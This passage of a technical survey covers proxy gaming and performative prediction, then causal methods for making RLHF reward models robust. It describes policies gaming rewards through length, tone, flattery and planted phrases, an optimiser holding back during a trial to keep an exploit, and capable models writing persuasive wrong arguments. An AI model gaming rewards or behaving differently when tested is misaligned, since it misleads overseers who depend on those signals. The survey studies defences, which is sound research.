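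Using a proxy can also change the cost of manipulating it. Once a credit score gives weight to other people's accounts, the owners of good accounts can rent them out. Kühne and colleagues report that an owner can earn about \$200 a month this way. The price may fall as more owners offer their accounts, and a lender who measured the cost of padding before announcing its formula would have done so before this market existed.

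## Using the optimiser's responses as new environments

A lender can record how applicants respond to a formula only after publishing it. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) describes the deployment of a predictive model as an intervention on the causal graph. Each version of a proxy is then an experiment, and applicants' responses to it form a new environment. These environments are more relevant than ones defined by region or past year, because in them applicants change the variables that the formula rewards.

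In the running example, ordinary data can't distinguish $X_1 \to Y \to X_2$ from the reverse chain. Suppose the lender scores people on the credit file $X_2$ alone, and raising income by one unit takes as much effort as padding the file by one unit. Applicants do one unit of each, so income and the ability to repay rise by 1 and the file rises by 2. At any given value of the file, the average ability to repay is then a third of a unit lower than before. Under the reverse chain, where the file causes the ability to repay, that average would not have changed.

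Yan and colleagues build on this idea with a general procedure in which the designer rewards one variable at a time and recovers the whole graph after as many deployments as there are variables. This avoids Miller and colleagues' hardness result because the designer no longer relies on ordinary data alone. The procedure assumes that there are no hidden common causes, that the designer has data from before any gaming, and that people put at least some effort into changing whatever the formula rewards.

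### Three goals that can conflict

Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod (2020), in *Causal Strategic Linear Regression*, distinguish three things a designer might want from such experiments: accurate predictions after people respond, better outcomes, and the true causal coefficients. They use a car insurer to illustrate the conflict between these goals. In their example, a driver's safety is the sum of having a motorcycle licence, driving defensively and some noise. The insurer doesn't record defensive driving but does record whether the customer owns a car, drives a minivan or has a motorcycle licence.

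Customers can buy a new car, which makes them drive more defensively to protect it. They can also learn to ride a motorcycle, which teaches them how motorcyclists behave but makes them more reckless. The table shows the results, calculated from the example's numbers, when the insurer gives one variable a weight of 1 and the others zero.

| Variable rewarded | True coefficient | Change in score | Change in safety |
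|---|---|---|---|
| Owning a car | 0 | +1 | +2 |
| Driving a minivan | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Motorcycle licence | 1 | +1 | −1 |

Rewarding car ownership improves safety most, although owning a car has no effect on safety. But the insurer would then misjudge customers who already owned a car. Minivans help predict safety because many of their drivers are careful parents. The licence is the only recorded cause of safety, yet rewarding it makes drivers less safe because, as in the nail factory, people raise one cause at the expense of another that the designer doesn't record.

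An insurer that cares most about safety can find the best linear rule without knowing any of this. It measures average safety under a score that rewards nothing, then rewards each recorded variable in turn and measures the change. Here the changes are 2, 0 and −1. The best rule of a given overall size has weights in those proportions, so it rewards car ownership and penalises licences. With $d$ recorded variables, this takes $d+1$ rounds, which the insurer can run at the same time on separate groups of customers.

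Accuracy is harder to optimise. Shavit and colleagues show that the error combines the formula's error on people who haven't responded with its error in predicting how much the response changes the outcome. Their method for minimising the total works when the formula fitted to ungamed data overestimates the benefit of people's responses, because the designer can then reduce the weights that are too high. If the formula underestimates the benefit, the designer has to raise weights without knowing by how much. Their method for finding the true coefficients requires the designer to record every cause of the outcome. In that case, the true coefficients achieve all three goals, so the goals no longer conflict.

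### The published formula as an instrument

Harris, Ngo and colleagues (2022), in *Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression*, estimate the true coefficients even when a hidden variable influences both the recorded variables and the target. They treat the published formula as an *instrument*, which has to meet three conditions:

- It changes the recorded variables.
- It affects the target only through those variables.
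- It is independent of the hidden characteristics of the people it applies to.

The lender can ensure the last condition by assigning formulas at random. For example, take the earlier case in which unrecorded family wealth $U$ affects both income $X_1$ and repayment, and let $Z$ be the price of the applicant's car:

$$X_1 := U+N_1, \qquad Z := U+N_Z, \qquad Y := X_1+U+N_Y.$$

Every term on the right except $X_1$ has variance 1. Income and the car are both signs of wealth, so ordinary regression gives them coefficients of 1.33 and 0.33, while the true coefficients are 1 and 0.

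Suppose applicants can work towards a promotion, which raises income by one unit and comes with a company car worth one unit more than their current car. They can also lease a better car, which raises only the car's value, $Z$. Each kind of effort costs the applicant half its square. The lender randomly assigns applicants to three formulas and compares the averages.

| Weights on income and car | Change in $X_1$ | Change in $Z$ | Change in $Y$ |
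|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 0 and 1 | +1 | +2 | +1 |

Rewarding the car improves repayment as much as rewarding income does, because people seek promotion to get the company car. The lender can separate the effects with a simple case of *two-stage least squares*. It estimates how the formulas change the recorded variables, then how they change repayment, and looks for coefficients $c_1$ and $c_2$ that connect the two. The second and third rows give $c_1+c_2=1$ and $c_1+2c_2=1$, so $c_1=1$ and $c_2=0$.

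Invariant causal prediction would reject income on the same data because wealth is unobserved. Two-stage regression works because it needs only the average of $Y-X_1$ to be the same in every group, which random assignment guarantees here.

Harris and colleagues point out that a designer can use small random variations around a reasonable formula, but smaller variations require more data. If the lender used only income and weighted it differently in two groups of 1,000 applicants each, weights of 0.5 and 1.5 would give a standard error of about 0.06, while weights of 0.9 and 1.1 would give one of about 0.3.

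Harris and colleagues tested the method on simulated applicants based on real data about 1,000 students. They set the true effect of SAT scores on university grades to zero and added hidden differences in background. Ordinary regression wrongly estimated that 100 extra SAT points raised the average grade by about 0.05 points, while the two-stage estimate converged to zero, the true effect. The method assumes that formulas and outcomes are linear, and that applicants know the formula and respond to it rationally at a quadratic cost. Harris and colleagues say that users would have to check those assumptions each time they apply the method.

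The car insurer's case violates the condition that the formula affects the target only through the recorded variables, because customers' actions also change how defensively they drive. The two-stage method would give car ownership a coefficient of 2 and the licence −1, when the true values are 0 and 1. The insurer could still use those coefficients to decide which variables to reward if it wants safer drivers, but not to identify which ones make driving safer by themselves.

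### Learning from ordinary retraining

A bank may not want to ignore most of an applicant's record just to run an experiment. Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues (2021), in *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics*, show that it can sometimes learn the causes by periodically refitting its formula to all the data so far. In their example, a university finds that the make of car parents drive to a visit day predicts an applicant's success. If the university rewards expensive cars, families will rent them, the correlation will weaken, and the next refit will give cars less weight. Effort put into school grades would improve performance at university, so grades would keep their weight.

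Using people's responses as new environments works only for the variables they change. Suppose two variables have true coefficients of 1 and 2, everyone starts with zero on both, and each person can raise one of them by one unit. If the first formula gives more weight to the first variable, everyone raises that one. The data then show that its coefficient is 1, but contain no information about the other. A common default is to choose the smallest weights that fit, which gives the second variable a weight of zero, so nobody ever raises it even though it is worth twice as much.

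Bechavod and colleagues solve this by giving a large weight to combinations of variables that the data leave undetermined. This gives people a reason to change something new, until eventually every variable has varied. While learning which variables matter, the designer may temporarily reward something worthless.

The changes also have to be real. If applicants lie about their income, the lender will learn that higher *stated* income doesn't improve repayment, but nothing about the effect of actually earning more.

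### Where repeated retraining settles

Retraining doesn't always lead to the true coefficients, or even to the most accurate formula. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a formula *performatively stable* if it is the best one for the data that result from using it, so refitting on those data doesn't change it. A formula is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest error when each formula is tested on the data that result from its own use.

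The earlier example in which half the applicants can pad their credit files, at a tenth of the cost of raising income, shows the difference. Let the formula put weight $w$ on the file and $1-w$ on income, plus a constant. Those who can pad add $10w$, so padding has variance $25w^2$, and the next refit gives the file a weight of

$$\frac{1}{2+25w^2}.$$

Starting from 0.5, the weight goes to 0.12, then 0.42, 0.15 and 0.38, and slowly settles at about 0.27. The error at this stable weight is 0.73, compared with 0.72 at the optimal weight of 0.22. Retraining gives the file too much weight because each refit treats the current padding as fixed and doesn't account for the extra padding that a higher weight would cause.

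The difference is small here, but retraining may not settle at all. If padding costs a twentieth as much as raising income, the weight on the file ends up alternating between 0.46 and 0.04. After a round with little padding, the lender gives the file the higher weight again, and the error rises to about 8.4. In the other rounds the error is about 0.95, only slightly below the error of 1 from using income alone.

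Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a unique stable point if $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, where $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data can shift per unit change in the formula's parameters, $\gamma$ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and $\beta$ limits how fast its gradient can change. If the loss also changes by at most $L$ per unit change in the data, the stable and optimal parameters are at most $2L\varepsilon/\gamma$ apart. When these conditions fail, a stable point can be much worse than the optimum, and Harris and colleagues cite an example where one *maximises* the error.

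*Causal Prediction Can Induce Performative Stability* (Kulynych, 2022) connects stability to the causal graph. One version of the abstract says that a model using only the target's direct causes needs no further adaptation after deployment, even if the model changes its environment. The other refers to the target's Markov blanket and says only that the model might not need further adaptation. The difference matters because, as Kühne and colleagues note, a Markov blanket can contain effects that the optimiser manipulates, and then it may not be invariant.

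In the example, a formula that uses only income is stable from the first round, but its error of 1 is higher than either weighted formula's. It also stays stable only while the lender leaves out the other variables. When the score ignores the credit file, nobody has a reason to pad the file, so it looks reliable in the new data. A lender that refits using every variable would give the file a weight of 0.5 again.

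Using only the recorded causes also doesn't ensure immediate stability if the prediction affects the outcome. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a bank that charges a high interest rate to someone it expects to default, which makes default more likely. They analyse a simple case with a variable $X$ that is 1 or −1, a forecast of $\tfrac12+\theta X$, and a true probability of $\tfrac12+\mu X+\varepsilon\theta X$. The stable value of $\theta$ is $\mu/(1-\varepsilon)$ and the optimal one is $\mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$. With $\mu=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.2$, these are 0.125 and 0.167. The optimal forecast is more extreme than the true probability, because pushing that probability away from one half makes the outcome easier to predict.

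### What the experiments cost

People bear the consequences of a bad formula while the designer is learning from it. In the insurer's example, the round that rewards motorcycle licences is informative because it makes customers drive less safely. The lender that starts with a weight of 0.5 on the credit file has an error of about 3.6 in the first round, and some of that error comes from loans to people who can't repay. Shavit and colleagues acknowledge that their methods substantially reduce accuracy in the short term.

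Changing the formula can also harm applicants. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) studies systems that tell rejected applicants how to be accepted next time. A company might advise would-be software engineers to earn a master's degree or to be more active on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. If many applicants use tools that generate GitHub activity automatically, that activity will no longer count once the model is refitted, and people who followed the advice may be rejected again. The degree is more likely to keep its value because it teaches people to program. König and colleagues therefore recommend advising people to change only the causes of the outcome being predicted.

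The designer also has to observe the target after the optimiser responds. Shavit and colleagues consider their approach best suited to outcomes that arrive quickly, such as short-term creditworthiness, and less suited to long-term professional success. A PhD committee may wait years to learn an applicant's research ability, and it usually sees the outcome only for those it admits.

*Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) notes that ordinary data often can't identify the effect of a prediction, and that the designer needs at least a record of the predictions. If a lender has always used one fixed formula, people with the same recorded variables have always received the same score, so the lender can't separate the effect of the score from the effect of the variables. Small random changes to the score help separate the two. Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2014), in *Feedback Detection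 for Live Predictors*, used local randomisation to detect whether a predictor was altering its own inputs, and tried the method on a system in a working search engine.

### An optimiser that plans ahead

These methods assume that people respond to the current formula and don't try to influence the next one. Shavit and colleagues assume that new people arrive in every round and say that people who return may require different techniques. Podimata notes that the vast majority of research on strategic responses assumes that people choose their best response to the announced rule. Perdomo and colleagues also assume that a given formula always produces the same distribution. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (2022) relaxes this assumption by letting the response depend on the population's current state as well as the formula.

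An optimiser that expects to face later versions may have a reason to behave well during the experiment. Suppose a lender tries out the formula $(X_1+X_2)/2$ for one round and will adopt it only if nobody pads the credit file. If padding costs a tenth as much as raising income, the optimiser's best level of padding is 5 units, which adds 2.5 to the score at a cost of 1.25. If it holds back in the trial, it gives up a net gain of 1.25 but can make that gain in every later round until the lender drops the formula. Two such rounds are enough to make holding back worthwhile. The file would look reliable in the lender's data, and the lender could not tell from the data that the optimiser was holding back.

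A single loan applicant has little reason to do this, because one person's behaviour hardly affects the lender's estimates. A credit repair company with thousands of customers might have a reason, and it would prefer a formula that rewards padding. Bechavod and colleagues point out that people generally prefer designers to emphasise whatever is easiest to manipulate.

The lender can make holding back less profitable by still randomly assigning some applicants to a formula without the file. If scores later rise faster than repayment among other applicants but not in this group, the lender can drop the file after a few rounds instead of many. It could also keep secret which rounds will determine the next formula. Neither measure helps much if a single round of gaming is profitable enough, because the optimiser can wait for the round with the largest loans.

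## Applying invariance criteria to learned reward models

Researchers have also applied these ideas to *reward models*, the learned scores that developers use to train chatbots. To build one, a developer shows people pairs of answers to the same prompt and asks which they prefer. The reward model learns to give each answer a score $r$, usually on the assumption that

$$P(\text{answer 1 preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}.$$

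If one answer scores one point higher than another, raters should prefer it 73% of the time. The developer then trains a language model, called the *policy*, to write high-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

Here the proxy is the reward model, and the optimiser is the policy and the training process that adjusts it. The target is the quality of an answer. Environments could be groups of raters, kinds of prompt or successive versions of the policy. The policy can manipulate features such as length, formatting, tone and flattery.

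A policy writes the whole answer, whereas a loan applicant can change only some of what the lender sees. The stable blanket therefore shrinks to the target's direct causes, because the developer can't safely add any of the target's effects that appear in the answer. Information from outside the answer, such as whether its code runs, can be a safe addition if the policy can't tamper with the test.

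### Approval and quality

Preference data record which answer a rater approved of, and that isn't always the better one. Length may truly cause approval, for example if raters skim and take a long answer as a sign of effort. Let $C$ be the quality of an answer's content, $L$ its length and $A$ the rater's approval:

$$C := N_C, \qquad L := C+N_L, \qquad A := C+cL+N_A,$$

where all the noise terms are standard normal. Suppose $c$ is 0.5 for every group of raters. Approval given content and length is then the same in every group, so the pair passes an invariance test. With varied enough environments, invariant causal prediction returns both variables, and it is right to do so, because length is a cause of approval. But a policy that pads its answers by two units gains a point without improving them. Adding more raters with the same taste doesn't help.

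Now suppose $c$ is 0.2 in one group and 0.6 in another. The pair of content and length fails, and so does content alone, because average approval is $1.2C$ in the first group and $1.6C$ in the second. No other set of features passes either. The developer can tell from the disagreement that something is wrong, but not which group, if either, values length correctly.

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, assume that the reward depends only on real causes of quality, such as factual accuracy, and that this relationship would stay the same with a different labeller. This assumption would avoid the problem, but approval in the example violates it even when all the raters agree. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) uses raters' stated reasons to steer the reward towards the features they meant to judge.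 That could separate accuracy from length when raters know why they chose an answer, but not when length swayed them without their noticing.

*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) simulates an easier case in which length has no effect on preference. A hidden variable, user engagement, affects both content and length, and the reward model takes length and a noisy measure of content as inputs. Ordinary regression gives length a weight of about 0.53, so padding an answer raises its score. A causal version of the reward gives length a weight near zero. The simulation doesn't train a language model. It represents optimisation only by adding length to answers whose content stays fixed.

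The zero weight depends on an assumption in Fokoué's method, which treats length as a nuisance and removes its influence before estimating the effect of content. If all the variables are normal, the same data could also arise when raters do give length a weight of 0.53, and the developer couldn't tell which was the case. The noise in the content measure also matters, because ordinary regression would give length no weight either if content were measured exactly.

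### What each method keeps constant

One approach is to list the shortcuts and penalise the reward model for relying on them. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, note that invariant risk minimization needs labels for the misleading features, which preference data rarely have. Their method, PRISM, measures features such as length and variety of vocabulary directly, and uses another AI model to rate flattery. It then penalises any correlation between these features and the reward, and adjusts each comparison for how much the two answers differ in these features. On RewardBench, a standard set of fixed comparisons, PRISM was right 87.8% of the time, compared with 84.7% for an ordinary reward model of the same size and 87.0% for the best competing method.

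Removing the correlation can overcorrect. In the example above, true quality $C$ has a correlation of 0.71 with length, because better answers tend to be longer. The score $C-L/2$ has no correlation with length, but it falls by half a point for every extra unit of length, so a policy could raise it by shortening answers without improving their content. The developer wants a score that doesn't change when length changes but content doesn't. PRISM's list of measured features also includes helpfulness, which is presumably part of quality.

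Srivastava and colleagues come closer to that condition with counterfactual training pairs. Their method, Crome, uses an AI model to list the attributes that make an answer good, then rewrite answers to make one attribute better or worse. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. Since a rewrite may also change the length, they also attach the same two answers to an unrelated question and label the pair a tie. Neither answer is useful for that question, so differences in style shouldn't matter. Crome improved average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4%. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) also trains on ties, and selects them by how they affect the model's reliance on misleading features.

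With Crome, the developer doesn't have to list the shortcuts but must trust the AI model's list of what makes an answer good. The ties also don't rule out rewarding length, because a flexible reward model could learn to ignore it in irrelevant answers and still reward it in relevant ones.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CausalRM, a method meant to separate causes from shortcuts without listing either. It splits the reward model's internal summary of an answer into a "causal" part and a "non-causal" part, and calculates the score from the causal part alone. A second predictor is trained to predict the raters' preferences from the non-causal part, while training changes that part to make the predictions fail. Other training terms compress both parts while keeping enough information in them to rebuild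 the original summary.

Yang and colleagues prove that a split of this kind can identify the true causes of the reward. The proof requires that the non-causal features vary enough across environments and that the causal part has the same distribution in all of them. But the training objective doesn't use environments, so it can't directly distinguish a cause from a shortcut that predicts preferences equally well. If raters prefer long answers, length predicts their preferences, and the second predictor pushes length out of the non-causal part.

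The method nevertheless did well on fixed comparisons with a planted shortcut. Yang and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones in the training data, and to 30% of both in the test data. An ordinary reward model was right 59.2% of the time, 11.4 points less than without the planted phrase. CausalRM was right 70.6% of the time, a loss of 1.7 points, while two methods that need to know the shortcut in advance scored about 67%. Compression seems to explain much of this result. CausalRM's accuracy fell to 46.0% without the compression terms, but only to 67.3% without the second predictor.

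Song, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Reward Adjustment*, correct an existing reward model that scores each step of a mathematical solution. In one of their examples, a step that required $x$ to be both at least 5 and at most $-5$ scored 0.973. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks down a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They then look for features whose activity differs between wrong steps with high scores and all other steps. For each such feature $Z$, they set it to each of its usual values, recalculate the score and take a weighted average:

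$$\text{adjusted score}=\sum_z E[\text{score}\mid \text{step}, Z=z]\,P(Z=z).$$

This is *backdoor adjustment*, a standard way to remove the influence of a common cause. The adjusted score no longer depends on how active the feature was. However, the method can find only shortcuts that already appear in the labelled steps, and it discards useful information if the feature is also a sign of sound reasoning. It lowered the scores of the wrong but high-scoring steps by only about 0.04 on average.

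A developer can also treat kinds of prompt as environments. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) combines preferences from one domain with unlabelled data from another. In one test, the reward model had to pick the odd one out among five foods. A model trained only on questions with four fruits, for example, could learn to pick whatever wasn't a fruit. Such models often did no better than chance on other food groups, while the domain-invariant model learned to pick the food that didn't belong with the other four.

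### What happens under optimisation

A reward model's accuracy on fixed comparisons can be a poor guide to how a policy will behave when it optimises the reward. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, a method called InfoRM was right on 66.1% of mathematical comparisons, close to the 67.9% of an ordinary reward model. But a policy trained against the ordinary reward solved 67.8% of the problems, while one trained against InfoRM solved 48.0%. The InfoRM policy had often stopped giving its final answer in the required format, a failure that the fixed comparisons hadn't revealed.

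The table compares results under optimisation from three groups. The last two columns give the share of correct answers without and with the causal or invariance method. For the safety tests, they give the share of requests that the policy handled correctly in every form.

| Method | Optimisation | Test | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor adjustment (Song and colleagues) | Search, fixed policy | MATH problems | 57.3% | 60.2% |
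| Backdoor adjustment | Search, fixed policy | GSM8K problems | 77.9% | 79.5% |
| CausalRM (Yang and colleagues) | One pass of reinforcement learning | Familiar maths sets | 67.8% | 74.0% |
| CausalRM | One pass of reinforcement learning | New maths sets | 83.1% | 89.6% |
| REx penalty (Wang, Yao and colleagues) | 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning | Safety | 71.2% | 35.4% |
| Anchored penalty | 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning | Safety | 71.2% | 84.6% |

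The search in the first two rows optimises only weakly. At each stage it generates eight candidates for the next step and keeps the four best partial solutions, but the policy is never trained on the scores. Ye and colleagues used similarly mild selection, choosing the best of eight answers, and also trained policies on answers that the reward model had compared. PRISM led to higher win rates in both cases. Srivastava and colleagues report gains for Crome as the number of candidates grows. Picking the best of eight raises a normally distributed score by 1.4 standard deviations on average, and picking the best of 1,000 raises it by 3.2. With either number, the developer is choosing only among answers that the existing model already writes.

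Reinforcement learning is a harder test, because the policy can change what it writes in response to the score. CausalRM's gains came from policies with 7 billion parameters. It led the best competing reward by 1.5 points on the familiar sets and 1.1 on the new ones, much less than its lead over the ordinary reward. These tests measure quality, since each problem has a known answer. For open-ended conversation, Yang and colleagues used another AI model to compare the policies. On familiar prompts, it judged the CausalRM policy better in 55% of cases and the ordinary one better in 12%, with ties in the rest. Two other AI models also judged CausalRM better, but all three could share the raters' bias toward certain styles.

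The safety results come from *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), which leaves the reward model unchanged and penalises differences in the policy's performance across environments, here different forms of the same request. Some forms are multiple-choice questions that a program can mark, and others are open-ended requests in misleading wording, which an AI judge scores. The ordinary REx penalty did harm because a policy can reduce the differences by getting worse at the forms it handles well. Wang and colleagues therefore treat performance on the checkable forms as a fixed reference, or anchor, and apply the penalty only to the others. On new sets of prompts, this raised the share of requests handled correctly in every form from 13.7% to 60.8%.

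Wang and colleagues also tested a reward that was deliberately easy to game. For open-ended requests, it gave a full score to any answer containing a phrase such as "I am sorry". With ordinary training, the policy soon got nearly perfect scores, but its results under a stricter judge showed that it had not become safe. With the anchored version, the policy also scored high and did much better under the stricter judge. The anchored version only works if some forms of each request have answers that a program can check, so it doesn't show how to measure quality where no such check exists.

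The way a policy changes during training can also reveal which shortcuts it has found. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, compare answers from before and after reinforcement learning and infer a reward that would explain the change. They break this reward into features, identify those that contribute unusually strongly to known examples of gaming, and retrain the policy without rewarding those features. The inferred rewards correlated at 0.89 or higher with the true ones, and retraining reduced gaming while keeping the policy's other abilities within 3% of their original level. The developer first has to find some examples of each kind of gaming, so this method repairs a reward after a policy has exploited it.

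### More capable optimisers

There are some reasons to expect these gains to last. Throughout Yang and colleagues' mathematics training run, CausalRM's score and the policy's accuracy moved together, while accuracy fell to varying degrees under the competing rewards. CausalRM also responds more reliably to real errors. When Yang and colleagues replaced only the final answer of a correct solution with a wrong one, CausalRM's score fell in 86% of cases, compared with 65% for an ordinary reward model. A developer can also use a larger reward model as policies improve. Increasing CausalRM from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters raised its accuracy on one set of difficult mathematical comparisons from 51.8% to 63.5%.

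Removing an easy shortcut can also make honest improvement the best remaining way to raise the score. Suppose the reward is $Q+0.5L+0.2T$, where $Q$ is quality, $L$ is length and $T$ is a confident tone, and the policy maximizes this reward minus a penalty of half the square of each change. The policy raises quality by 1, length by 0.5 and tone by 0.2. The score rises by 1.29, of which 0.29 comes from gaming length and tone. If the developer removes length from the reward, the score rises by 1.04, of which only 0.04 comes from gaming.

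But this depends on how much effort the remaining shortcuts take. If a more capable policy can change its tone with a hundredth of the effort, it raises $T$ by 20, and the score gains 4 points from tone and 1 from quality. A test of length alone would still show no problem. As *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) notes, limited preference data can't separate the true reward from incorrect alternatives, so a developer who removes one shortcut may leave others that nobody has thought to test. The planted phrase in CausalRM's test was also far simpler than the flattery a capable model could write.

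A more basic difficulty is that a reward model usually judges correctness from the text alone. A clear derivation and a confident conclusion are signs of a correct answer, but a policy can produce them without being correct, just as an applicant can overstate their income on a form. These signs may be reliable while policies are too weak to fake them well. They could become unreliable once a policy can write convincing arguments whose errors the reward model can't detect, even if the reward doesn't depend on length, tone or flattery. In mathematics, developers could detect this by checking the answers. In open-ended conversation, if the only other evidence is approval from human raters or AI judges, the same arguments may convince them too.
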